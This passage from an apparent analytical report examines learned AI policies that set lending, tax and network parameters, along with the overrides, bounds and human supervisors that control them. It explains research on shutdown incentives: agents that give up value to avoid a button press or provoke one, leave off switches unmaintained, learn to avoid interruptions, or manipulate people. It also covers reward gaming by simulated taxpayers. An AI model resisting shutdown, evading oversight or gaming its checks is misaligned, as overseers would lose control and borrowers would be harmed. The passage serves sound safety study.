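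An agent with full freedom still beats the fixed setting if b is below about 0.29. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that a capable AI system with somewhat wrong values can be a better choice than a perfectly aligned one that can do little.

Melumad and Shibano (1991) later let the bias vary with θ and found that an interval was still best if the bias did not vary much. Otherwise, the best list could shrink to two values. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) gave general conditions for an interval to be best and showed that they hold when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. This theory gives some support for putting simple bounds on a setting, provided that whoever chooses within them is well informed and not too biased.

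### Errors of unknown size and direction

This model fits a learned policy badly because the model's agent knows the right value but prefers another. A learned policy may instead get the value wrong, and its error can change with market conditions.

Some of its errors do resemble a bias. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes *reward misspecification*, in which designers give a system an incomplete objective. Qu and colleagues' reward leaves out liquidations, so it could push a policy consistently in one direction, though nobody would know the bias b in advance.

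Choosing the cap of 0.7 also requires knowing the direction of the bias. A policy that always set the rate 0.3 too low would never exceed that cap, so the expected loss would be 0.090, the same as with no cap.

Rare failures raise the same difficulty. If a policy is exactly right 95% of the time and jumps to 1 the rest of the time, perhaps because of a false price, the best cap is about 0.82, which reduces the expected loss from 0.017 to 0.011. If the failures went to 0 instead, the same cap would raise the loss to 0.019, because it would stop no failures and block some correct high values. Operators therefore can't set a policy's bounds well without evidence of how it fails, which a good average score does not provide.

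*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) also drops the assumption that the principal knows how often each value of θ occurs, so she judges a rule by its worst case. By that measure, no fixed rule beats full freedom if b is at most 0.5, and none beats a fixed setting if b is larger. The cap at 1 − b still does no harm, because its largest possible loss is b², the same as with full freedom.

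Setting the bounds at random can lower the principal's worst-case expected loss. When b is 0.5, the best fixed rule has a worst-case loss of 0.25. He and colleagues consider a principal who fixes the setting at 0.25 a third of the time and otherwise lets the agent choose between 0.5 and 1. Her worst-case expected loss is 0.1875, compared with about 0.17 under the best random rule. That rule always allows a default setting of about 0.41, never allows settings between that default and 0.59, and sometimes allows a range of settings above 0.59.

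The same rule remains optimal if the principal knows only an upper limit on the bias, even if the bias varies with θ. This is closer to what someone supervising a learned policy would know, although they must also know the direction of the bias. A lender would struggle to defend bounds drawn by lottery to the borrowers subject to them. Using the gap without the lottery would not help in the worst case, since no fixed rule gets below 0.25.

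A principal can also let the agent propose a value but keep the right to veto it. According to *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022), Mylovanov showed in 2008 that a veto can do as well as the best list of permitted values if the principal also chooses what happens after a refusal. For an automatic system, that outcome is the fallback setting, and a veto helps little if the fallback is as bad as the rejected change.

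*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on the distinction between formal and real authority to warn that a system can gain real control by selecting the options and framing the trade-offs, even while managers keep the right to approve decisions.

### What a veto is worth

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) calculated when a machine that serves a human should let her stop it. In their model, a robot can act immediately without asking her, propose the action and wait for her answer, or switch itself off. It aims to benefit her but is unsure what the action is worth to her.

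Suppose a change of setting is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. A policy that acts alone gets 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and one that switches itself off gets 0. A perfect supervisor approves the good changes and blocks the bad ones, so deferring to her yields 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse for a robot than acting alone, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

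Real supervisors make mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability e in either case, deferring yields

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only when e is below one third. A supervisor who decides by tossing a coin lowers the result to 2, half of what the system achieves alone. Experiments described later measure how often real supervisors err.

Some errors reduce the yield more than others. If the reviewer wrongly blocks a share f of good changes and wrongly approves a share g of bad ones, the yield is 8 − 8f − 4g. A reviewer who approves everything leaves the yield at 4, so the review only takes time and protects nobody. One who blocks everything reduces it to 0.

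Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. She approves a change worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic she is. With β = 10, she blocks 27% of the good changes above but approves only 12% of the bad ones, and deferring yields 5.4. This model is optimistic about human error, since a tired reviewer's mistakes may depend more on how many changes she has already approved than on what is at stake in the next one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes such assumptions as typically unrealistic and solves the game for arbitrary patterns of error.

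The system's confidence matters as much as the supervisor's skill. If it estimates a 99% chance that a change is good, its estimated yield is 9.7 from acting alone and 9.9 − 10.1e from deferring to a supervisor with error rate e, so it should defer only if the supervisor errs less than 2% of the time. This rule is sensible if the 99% is accurate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But if the true chance is 80%, the system bypasses a supervisor with a 10% error rate who would have raised the yield from 4 to 6.8.

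Making a system less confident than the evidence warrants also has a drawback, because the system then asks for permission more often and achieves less. In their simulations, the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

A policy whose only output is an interest rate cannot disable its own override. The system's designers decide which changes wait for approval, and the game mainly helps them calculate when approval is worthwhile. They should estimate the probability of harm using the policy's record rather than the confidence it outputs.

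The game covers only a single decision, and the supervisor has enough information to judge the action. A reviewer of lending settings, by contrast, may see much less of the market than the policy does. In the game, the supervisor is also the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that, with other sources, a robot might have reason to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

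### How training can weaken an override

A human override usually reduces the reward for the behavior it interrupts, so a system that continues reinforcement learning while in use can learn to avoid situations in which people step in.

Orseau and Armstrong illustrate this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a worker shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Fetching a box then earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. Similarly, if operators blocked half of a lending-rate policy's increases above 5 points, training might favour a series of 4-point increases that nobody reviews.

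Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as an action temporarily forced on a learning system. They call the system *safely interruptible* if interruptions leave no lasting bias in what it learns, so that in the long run it behaves as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They ask which learning algorithms have this property.

Q-learning can, because it values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next, whether or not the system went on to take that action. Leaving aside the discount on later rewards, going outside keeps its value of 1, because the best next action is still to carry in the box. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action that actually came next, so the shutdowns lower its estimate to 0.5. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible: it uses an action the system would have chosen itself.

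The proof for these two algorithms requires a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and a system that keeps trying every action in all of them. If a stop command always worked, the system might never explore some situations, so the proof also requires stop commands to fail at random, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. Orseau and Armstrong prove that a failure probability equal to a constant divided by the logarithm of the number of steps is sufficient. With the constant at 1, about one command in seven would fail at step 1,000 and one in fourteen at step 1,000,000. Operators can repeat a failed command at the next step, but few would want to rely on such commands in a live market.

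Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Their definition also does not extend naturally to several learners at once, according to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, because each learner can also learn from the others' interruptions. Connected lending pools would have this problem if each had its own learning policy.

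Freezing the policy while it is in use postpones the difficulty. Qu and colleagues trained theirs on a fixed record, so overrides could not affect it until someone retrained it. The record used for retraining would include the overrides, and the operators would have to mark them.

Operators would also have to decide what the policy should learn from human interruptions. Safe interruptibility assumes that the reward is correct and that interruptions are unrelated to the task. If the reward omits liquidations and a human blocks a change that would have caused many, a safely interruptible policy will propose the same change again. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a block is evidence that the action was bad. Operators should therefore add vetoes of harmful changes to the next training set as examples of harm, and leave out pauses for maintenance.

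### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) address systems capable enough to plan around their operators. They call a system *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists outside correction, does not deceive its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and keeps its programmers able to correct it even as it changes itself or builds new systems. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had held back a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

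Soares and colleagues studied the simplest case, a system with a shutdown button. Suppose continuing to run is worth 100 to the system, being shut down is worth 0, and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The system then gains by giving up anything less than 50 to make sure they don't press it. If the programmers make shutdown worth 150 instead, the system gains by provoking them to press the button.

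*Utility indifference*, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, removes both incentives by making the two outcomes equally valuable. When someone presses the button, the system receives the value of shutting down plus a correction:

correction = expected value if nobody presses − expected value of shutdown if someone presses

Here the correction is 100. Soares and colleagues proved that such a system shuts down when told to and will not give up anything merely to change the chance of a button press. They also found two faults.

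The system will also make no effort to keep the button working. In the paper's example, it writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines respond to the button takes any extra effort, the system leaves that feature out, because the correction offsets any loss from what goes wrong at shutdown. A program that adjusts one lending pool and sets up helper programs for others would raise the same concern, since stopping it might leave the helpers running.

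The other fault is that the correction gives the system a reason to have the button pressed when there is bad news. Suppose the system gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the coin is worth 5 on average. Suppose it can also build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value if the button isn't pressed is 10, and the correction gives the system 10 when the arm presses it. Building the arm therefore looks worth 10 to the system, even though the arm doesn't affect how the coin lands.

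Much simpler systems can have a version of this fault because of how people score them. If an operator excludes days with an override from the performance record, the record would keep a gambling policy's good days and drop its bad ones, provided that people intervened when the gamble failed. Training on that record would reward gambling. Days with an override should therefore stay in the score, including the losses up to when someone stepped in.

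*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes the opposite design, a system whose goal is to be shut down. If it found a way to escape control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. Soares and colleagues had objected that such a system might manipulate people into shutting it down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* considers this problem less serious than they did. On a lending platform, the design would need a sound fallback setting, since the system could stop at any moment.

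Soares and colleagues concluded that no known proposal met all their requirements. For governance parameters, a narrow policy avoids most of the problem. If the policy can only propose a number, and separate code applies the bounds and the override, the policy has no means of building a device to interfere with the override.

### What a rollback leaves behind

When an override comes too late, the institution or platform can only roll back the change and, where that falls short, provide a remedy. After the rate jumped, the looper described earlier paid about $67 a day more in interest than her holdings earned. If the jump was an error, the lender can restore the old rate and refund the excess interest, which anyone can calculate.

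Liquidation is harder to put right, as the 2026 cases described later show. In the earlier example, a borrower lost $6,300 of her $7,400 of ether to settle a $6,000 debt, so she was $300 worse off at the time of sale. If the price then recovers enough that her original ether would be worth $10,000, the part she lost would be worth about $8,500, and her loss after subtracting the debt would be about $2,500. The lender has to choose which date's price to use for compensation, and the later price gives about eight times as much.

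When a change can do harm of this kind, being able to wait has value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed the choice between developing a piece of land and preserving it. Once the land is built on, it is too late to act on new knowledge about the damage, whereas preserved land can still be developed later. The OECD describes this *quasi-option value* as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

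Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that it takes the same form as the value of postponing an investment in finance. If U is the uncertain worth of the change and refusing it is worth 0:

option value = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the average result of deciding after the uncertainty is resolved, and the second is the result of deciding now. For a change worth +10 or −20 with the earlier probabilities, the option value is 8 − 4 = 4. A perfect supervisor provides the same gain, because in both cases somebody finds out whether the change is good before making it.

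Waiting can be the wrong choice even when its option value is positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, criticised another economist for confusing option value with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. In the example, waiting is right only if the delay costs less than 4. If the change would prevent more than 4 of bad debt during the delay, the lender should make it now, even if it is irreversible.

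The argument also depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives independently of the decision from information that only the action can produce. An oil company, for instance, may have to drill before it knows whether a field contains oil. Both kinds occur with automatic settings. An engineer can check a suspicious price feed while the setting stays where it is, so there is good reason to wait. But a lender can learn how borrowers respond to a new rate only by charging it, so a small trial is usually better than waiting. How small the trial should be depends on how much can be learned from each extra step, which Fisher and Hanemann regard as an empirical question.

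AI safety researchers have tried to measure lost options directly, so that training can penalise them. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues introduced one such measure, *relative reachability*, in 2018. It compares the situations a system could still bring about after an action with those it could have brought about had it done nothing, and each loss adds to a penalty.

Suppose that next month a borrower could still have the loan, have repaid it and recovered her ether, or have lost the ether. If the system does nothing, all three outcomes remain possible. After a liquidation, only the third does, so with equal weights the penalty is two thirds, and restoring the threshold does not reduce it. But the penalty depends on which situations are listed. If the list covers only the platform's settings and not who owns what, the liquidation has no penalty because the old threshold can still be restored.

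*Attainable utility preservation*, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2020), replaces the list with a set of auxiliary goals. It measures how much an action changes the system's ability to achieve each goal, compared with doing nothing. Suppose a cut in a liquidation threshold raises the score for "depositors can withdraw" from 0.90 to 0.95 and lowers the score for "borrowers keep their collateral" from 0.90 to 0.40. The penalty is the sum of the two changes, 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55. Gains count as well as losses because a system that becomes able to achieve much more may be escaping control.

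Both groups demonstrated their measures in small grid worlds, where listing the situations or goals is much easier than in a market with thousands of borrowers. Penalising every departure from inaction also makes a system cautious, which can increase losses in a crash.

### Acting before a human can answer

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm, and the system can either act immediately or wait for a person. Let p be the probability that the alarm is right, h the harm per hour while a real problem continues, T the hours until a human responds, and c the cost of acting on a false alarm. Waiting costs p × h × T on average, and acting costs (1 − p) × c. The system should act on its own if

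p × h × T > (1 − p) × c

or, solved for p, if p is greater than c/(c + hT). With h = 100 and c = 1,000:

| Human response time | Act automatically if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 0.99 |
| 1 hour | 0.91 |
| 6 hours | 0.625 |
| 48 hours | 0.17 |
| 120 hours | 0.08 |

The system should leave almost everything to a person on call who answers within minutes. But if every correction has to pass through a five-day timelock, like the one in a case described later, acting on an alarm that is probably false can do less harm than waiting.

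The probability p is easy to overestimate. Suppose a detector catches 99% of real emergencies and gives a false alarm in 1% of ordinary checks. If one check in 1,000 coincides with a real emergency, only about 9% of its alarms are right. That is enough to justify automatic action when the response time is 120 hours, but not when it is 6 or 48 hours.

The formula can also be used to calculate the value of faster supervision. For an alarm with p = 0.3 and a 48-hour response time, waiting costs 1,440 and acting costs 700, so the system should act. If a person could respond within 6 hours, waiting would cost only 180, which is 520 less per alarm than acting. The operator can compare that saving with the cost of a night shift.

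A less harmful automatic action also lowers the cost. If the system can pause new loans, with c = 100, and this stops the harm just as well, the p required at 6 hours falls from 0.625 to 0.14. If the pause stops only half the harm, the required p is 0.25. Cutting a liquidation threshold might have c = 10,000 because its effects are so hard to repair, and would then require a p of 0.94. These figures support the reversibility test that Zheng and colleagues use, in which the system takes steps that are easy to undo and a person decides on the rest.

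The rule assumes that the person decides correctly once she responds. If she might not, waiting is worth less, so the threshold falls. The rule also assumes that h is constant. Losses in a crash can accelerate, which also favours acting earlier.

The two costs also fall on different people, which is a harder problem. On a lending platform, depositors bear much of the harm from delay, and borrowers bear the cost of a false alarm, c. The formula adds these losses together as if one person bore them both. If the platform promised in advance to compensate borrowers for false alarms, it would take on part of c and have its own reason to keep false alarms rare.

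## Simulations and group experiments with learned rule-setting

Researchers can't easily check in a live market whether a learned policy meets the conditions that theory sets, so they have started with models and games. They have trained policies to set tax rates, interest rates and borrowing limits in simulated economies, and let groups of volunteers play under learned rules for dividing money. None of these studies put a learned policy in charge of a real institution.

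### Taxpayers that learn too

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network that sets taxes, called the *planner*, together with the simulated workers it taxes. The workers gather wood and stone on a grid, trade them, and build houses for coins. More skilled workers earn more per house. A run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets the marginal tax rate for every income bracket, and the workers share the revenue equally. The planner observes trading but not the workers' skill. Its reward is the rise in social welfare, which the researchers measured either as the workers' average utility, with extra weight on low earners, or as equality multiplied by productivity.

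Training both sides at once is unstable because changing the tax rates changes which work pays, and the workers' response changes which rates are best. The researchers therefore trained the workers first. They phased in the cost of labour and then exposed the workers to largely random taxes, so that the workers could respond to many schedules before the planner began to optimise its own.

Zheng, Trott and colleagues say their method avoids the Lucas critique because the simulated taxpayers adapt to each new policy. This is true within the model, and it is an advantage over fitting a policy to historical data. But it holds outside the model only if real taxpayers adapt as the simulated ones do, which the study does not test.

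The main baseline was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. It calculates the best tax rates from the income distribution and the *elasticity*, which measures how strongly incomes respond to the share people keep after tax. In a simple economy where each worker makes a single decision, the formula is optimal, and the planner arrived at nearly the same rates. In the economy with trade, the planner did better than the formula. With four workers, the planner raised the weighted utility by about 8% and equality times productivity by about 12%. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

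The comparison was fair to the formula because the researchers tried many values of the elasticity and used the best one, about 3. A standard regression on the simulated tax records gave 0.87, so an official who measured the elasticity in the usual way would have put the wrong number into the formula. Trade explains much of the gap between the two values. When the rate on high incomes rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, so the poorest workers earned less even though the higher rate didn't apply to them.

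In the four-worker economy, the planner's own schedule was unusual in putting the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest on the brackets just below and above. Some high earners learned to exploit schedules with falling rates by alternating low and high incomes. For example, if the rate is 10% up to 39 coins, 50% from 39 to 160, and 10% above that, a worker who earns 150 coins in each of two years pays about 119 in tax. One who earns 39 in the first year and 261 in the second has the same total income but pays about 78. Steadily rising rates remove this advantage, and the researchers did not see the behavior under their version of the US federal schedule.

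The reported gains already account for this tax gaming. The planner thus passed a test that most learned policies never face, with workers actively looking for ways around its rules. But the workers could only make moves that the simulation included, so they could shift income between years but could not hide it or leave the country.

Zheng, Trott and colleagues write that the simulated economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the tax schedules, so a taxpayer who asked for the reasons behind a rate would not get an answer. The schedules changed when different workers started in the resource-rich half of the map. The researchers take this as evidence that the method adapts, but it also means that a planner's rates may suit only the economy it trained in. They describe the work as a first step that is not ready for real policy. The follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven,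 Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), calls itself a proof of concept and does not endorse using the learned policies for actual policymaking.

Central-bank studies have usually used a simpler design, in which fitted equations represent the economy. Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021), in *Optimal Monetary Policy Using Reinforcement Learning*, estimated such equations from quarterly US data for 1987 to 2007. Their policy sets the interest rate in response to inflation and the output gap, the difference between actual output and what the economy can sustain. They trained it to minimise the central bank's loss, a penalty for missing its inflation and output-gap targets. The learned rules outperformed common hand-written rules and the rates the Federal Reserve actually set. When a neural network represented the economy, they cut the loss by more than 43%.

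This result assumes that the equations would have stayed the same under the new policy, which Lucas disputed. The data also end before the 2008 financial crisis. But Hinterlang and Tänzer compared the rules in standard macroeconomic models too, and the rules still performed well. This check is worth copying, because a policy that works only in its own training model has probably learned that model's errors.

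Karten and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, returned to taxation with language models in place of trained workers. Up to a hundred simulated people, with incomes and backgrounds drawn from US census statistics, decide how much to work. Another language model proposes tax rates and revises them after seeing the results. It learns only from what accumulates in its prompt, so it is a learned policy in a looser sense than the others here. Its tax schedules improved welfare compared with Saez's formula. The simulated people are more varied than workers who only maximise a utility function, but the simulation cannot show whether real people would respond to a tax as a language model does.

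### Lending pools with scripted borrowers

The simulated users are much simpler in *Auto.gov*, the lending study by Xu and colleagues. Their policy adjusts the *collateral factor*, the share of a deposit's value that counts towards borrowing. In their model, this factor also sets the point at which a loan becomes unhealthy, so it combines two settings that Aave keeps separate, the maximum loan and the liquidation threshold. The policy can raise, lower or leave unchanged the factor for each of three pools, one holding ether, one a dollar token and one an invented, more volatile token.

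The method is a deep Q-network, a neural network trained by the Q-learning described earlier. For each pool, it receives ten numbers describing the state of the market. The reward comes from the lender's *net position*, which is its reserves minus its bad debt.

In the 2023 version of the study, a single scripted user represents the whole market. This user deposits when the terms compare well with those elsewhere, borrows when interest is low, and becomes more cautious after a liquidation or a change in a collateral factor. At random moments, the user launches an attack that multiplies the price of the invented token by 200, then pledges the overpriced tokens, borrows as much of the other two assets as possible, and does not repay.

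No ordinary collateral factor could stop such an attack. The attacker starts with 20,000 of the tokens, which count as 4 million at the false price, while the other two pools start with 30,000 between them. Even a factor of 1% would let the attacker empty both. The attack takes place within a single step, so the policy cannot respond during it and can only limit the damage by setting low factors in advance.

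The trained policy kept collateral factors lower when its training included attacks, but it still set them moderately high because attacks were rare and more lending brought more profit. This is a reasonable way to maximise the lender's net position, though a depositor might prefer less profit and a smaller chance of losing everything.

In their revised 2025 version, Xu and colleagues report that in simulations with attacks, the policy's final profit was over 60% higher than the baseline agent's. On real market data, the policy beat the best alternative by 14% and a static baseline tenfold. The 14% is more informative, because a static baseline can be very weak. In the 2023 version, the static baseline kept all three factors at 80% throughout, even though a competent risk manager would have changed the factor for the token under attack. That version also illustrates the trained policy with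 runs that scored in the top quarter, so a typical run may have done worse.

All these figures measure the lender's profit, and the reward excludes borrowers' losses. In the 2023 model, outside money repays an unhealthy loan, which immediately puts cash back into the pool. A liquidation costs the lender only the income lost when the user borrows less afterwards. The policy discounts future rewards by 5% per daily step, so income lost two weeks from now has about half its full weight, and income lost three months from now about 1%. This training gives the policy little incentive to avoid liquidations that the lender could prevent.

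Xu and colleagues add a fail-safe outside the network. The revised version checks that each new factor is valid and caps each change at 2.5%, so that any harm would be gradual and the community could notice and correct it. The cap protects the lender better than it protects individual borrowers, because a single cut of that size can still expose a loan already close to liquidation.

After training, the policy changed the factors less often than at the start because the researchers had scripted the user to become more cautious after every change. The result is therefore not evidence that stable settings are good for a lending market.

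Qu and colleagues used Aave's records, rather than a scripted user, to train the interest-rate policy introduced in the opening section. They compared three training methods and preferred the one that combines reinforcement learning with imitation of Aave's past rates, partly because its training errors shrank smoothly. This shows that the training was stable, but it doesn't show that the rates were good for anyone.

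Their main numerical result is that interest rates were more volatile under the learned policy than under Aave's rules. In normal periods, the standard deviation of rate changes was 0.45% to 1.57% higher. In stressed periods of 2024, it was 33% higher for one borrowing rate, 56% higher for another, and 84% higher for one of the rates paid to depositors. Qu and colleagues interpret this as finer and faster control.

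The higher standard deviation of daily rate changes is hard to reconcile with their description of smoother, smaller adjustments. If a rate rises by 4 points over four days, the standard deviation of the daily changes is about 1.7 points for a single jump and 0 for four equal steps. Spreading the same rise over more days lowers the figure, so a higher one means that the policy moved rates more in total or in larger steps. It did so even though the reward penalises rate changes. Some of the extra movement may have been useful, but borrowers would have had to bear it.

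The policy reacted faster than Aave's rules to the failure of FTX in November 2022, USDC's loss of its dollar peg in March 2023 and the fall in ether in August 2024. This is weaker evidence than it looks about how the policy handles crises, because its training data included all three events, though nobody had labelled them as crises. A fairer test would train the policy without the data from March 2023 and then check what it proposed for that month.

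Qu and colleagues inferred better protection from the size of the policy's changes to the borrowing rate, which were larger for ether than for bitcoin. They did not measure bad debt, and a large rate change does not necessarily prevent losses.

In a lending pool, borrowers' interest pays the depositors, so the pool owes more than it earns if the deposit rate exceeds the borrowing rate times utilisation. The learned policy changes the two rates separately, and Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no hard safety constraints apply to its actions, so it could exceed this limit. Suppose utilisation is 80%, and the policy lowers the borrowing rate to 3.5% and raises the deposit rate to 3%. Borrowers then pay interest equal to 2.8% of deposits a year, while the pool owes depositors 3%. Both rates are well within any sensible bounds, but a simple check of the deposit rate against the borrowing rate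 times utilisation would catch the error.

### What simple checks stopped

Two studies from 2026 directly tested limits on a learning system. One is the simulation by de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz described earlier, in which a learned system chooses AI agents for financial tasks. The limits made less difference in payments monitoring than in fraud detection, even though the system had to pull back nearly one update in five in payments monitoring and about one in 250 in fraud detection. In payments monitoring, the limits held the leading agent's selection probability to 95.0% instead of 98.5%.

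The limits barely reduced performance. Each task earned +1 for a correct result and −1 for a wrong one, and the average in fraud detection was 0.358 with limits and 0.362 without, or about 68% correct either way. A simple hand-written rule that ranked the agents by a fixed score, with no learning, did better than both, averaging 0.422, or about 71% correct. It also beat both learned versions in the other two scenarios. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz object that this rule keeps choosing the same agents, but an institution that wanted correct results would have had no reason in these tests to use the learned system, with or without limits.

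In *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense* (2026), Jamshidi, Shahabi and colleagues let a language model edit the limits themselves. They tested this by defending a network of internet-connected devices, emulated on one computer. A learned policy at each network switch decides whether to allow, slow down, drop or quarantine traffic. The stronger measures need new instructions from a central controller. Too many at once overload it, so a defence that blocks every suspicious connection can itself bring down the network.

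At longer intervals, the language model reads a summary of recent events and proposes an edit to the settings that govern all the switches. The edit can change which actions the switches may take, the load at which restrictions begin, and the weights in their reward. This is the highest of the four degrees of delegation because the system changes both the bounds and the objective, but ordinary code keeps the edits within ranges that people fixed in advance.

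The code first rejects any proposal that it cannot read or that breaks the required format. It then runs the old and new settings through the same simulated attacks. An edit passes only if it respects the hard safety limits and does not make detection, network delay or controller load worse by more than a small tolerance. The language model must also approve the result, but it cannot override a failed check. If anything goes wrong, the old settings stay in force.

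The checks let through 11 of the model's 25 proposed edits and stopped 14, which included seven violations of the hard safety limits. Without the checks, the system would have put dangerous settings into force. Over the whole experiment, the share of runs with a catastrophic overload fell from 11.6% to 2.3%. The average detection score improved much less, from 0.773 with reinforcement learning alone to 0.785.

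Jamshidi and colleagues also report that accepted edits raised the detection score by 0.006 on average, while rejected edits lowered it by 0.028, a highly significant difference. Some difference was bound to appear, because the checks accept or reject edits partly on that same score. To show that accepted edits help, the researchers would have to measure them again under attacks that weren't used to decide which edits to accept.

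The same language model, GPT-4o mini, proposes the edits, designs the attacks that test them and gives the final approval. If it overlooks a kind of attack when writing an edit, it may well overlook the same kind when designing the test. Jamshidi and colleagues state that the checks "do not guarantee safety under different conditions". They also assume that attackers can send traffic but cannot falsify the network's measurements. For a lender, the equivalent would be to assume that its price feeds are always right.

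### Rules that people voted on

Simulated users do only what their designers or their training allow, so experiments with people are a harder test. In *Human-Centred Mechanism Design with Democratic AI*, Koster and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to divide money in an online investment game. Each of four players receives coins, some more than others, and decides how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60% and is paid back to the players according to a rule.

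The choice of rule matters most when players start with unequal amounts. Suppose one player has 10 coins and gives 5, two players have 2 coins and give 1 each, and a fourth has 2 coins and gives nothing. The fund of 7 coins grows to 11.2, and three simple rules divide it as follows:

| Rule | Rich player | Each poor player who gave | Poor player who gave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal shares | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
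| in proportion to coins given | 8.0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| in proportion to the share of one's own coins given | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0 |

Splitting the fund equally rewards a player who gave nothing. Splitting it in proportion to the coins each player gave preserves the original inequality. The remaining rule avoids both problems, but the rich player gets back less than the 5 coins she put in, so she may stop contributing, which would shrink the fund for everyone.

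Koster and colleagues first recorded how people played and voted under human-designed rules, and trained neural networks to imitate them. They then trained the policy on these simulated players. The policy observed what players had and what they gave, and its reward was the number of votes it won. New groups of people then played under the learned rule and a human-designed one, and the majority voted for the learned rule. It compensated players who had started with less, but paid back very little to those who gave less than about half of their coins.

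This result is stronger evidence than success in simulation, because the policy had not learned from the behaviour of the people who voted. Using votes as the reward also answers an objection to the lending studies, since the people under the rule decided what counted as success. But votes are an imperfect measure of fairness. In a group with one rich and three poorer players, a rule can win three to one by taking as much from the rich player as she will tolerate. Borrowers close to liquidation would usually be a minority on a lending platform too, and could be outvoted in the same way.

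In *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning to Promote Sustainable Human Behaviour on a Common Pool Resource Problem* (2024), Koster and colleagues then studied a shared resource that can run out. The policy hands out resources from a common pool, and each player chooses how much to keep and how much to return with interest. If too few players return anything, the pool empties. The policy was rewarded for the players' total gain and was again trained with imitations of human players.

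With real players, the learned policy produced a larger surplus than the baselines, which gave either to everyone unconditionally or to players according to what they had returned. The learned policy was more generous when the pool was full. It temporarily gave less to players who kept everything, and they could receive more again by resuming cooperation.

The researchers then examined what the policy did and wrote a simple rule that imitated it. The rule performed about as well, and players liked it better. This may be the most useful result in this group of studies for governance parameters. If training can discover a good policy that people can write down as a formula, an institution could adopt the formula as a feedback rule without deploying the network. The approach worked for a game with few players and few choices, but it may fail where the best policy depends on dozens of market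 conditions.

All these games were short, so the players had little time to work out how a rule responded to them. Unlike users of a lending market, they also could not build software to exploit the rule or sell the method to others.

### Testing with users who look for weaknesses

A developer could test a lending policy more severely by training simulated users against the policy, an idea borrowed from the AI Economist. Xu and colleagues themselves suggest giving users their own objectives and letting them learn. The developer would freeze the policy, reward a simulated large depositor only for its own profit, and check whether it learned to make money by manipulating the market.

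If she finds one, the policy needs more work. If she doesn't, the policy may be sound, or the simulated depositor may be bad at searching. To distinguish between these cases, the developer can first test her on a rule with a known weakness, such as Aave's two-slope curve. In the pool from the opening example, a depositor who owns $60 million of the $100 million earns about $1.7 million a year. If she withdraws $10 million, the rate spikes, and her remaining $50 million earns at a rate of about $12.3 million a year while the spike lasts. A simulated depositor who can't find this trick isn't good enough at searching to test a learned policy.

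## Experiments on human supervisors, and what the law asks of them

A policy that does well in simulation can still fail in use, and most plans for automatic settings rely on a person to catch it when it does. In the off-switch game, that person is worth consulting only if she judges well enough. Researchers have measured how well people judge by giving bank staff, doctors and paid online workers advice presented as coming from an AI system, some of it wrong or biased.

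### Bias, inattention and lost skill

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automatic system's wrong advice even when other information contradicts it. For example, a reviewer might approve a cut in a liquidation threshold even though her screen lists the healthy loans that the cut would expose to liquidation. *Complacency* is the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works, and so to miss failures that it doesn't report. If a price feed freezes and no alarm sounds, a complacent operator may not notice until borrowers complain.

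Researchers had mostly studied automation complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the experiments and traced both to the way people divide their attention. They found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with monitoring, in experts as well as beginners. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, separate the two by the kind of failure, with wrong advice triggering automation bias and missing advice exposing complacency.

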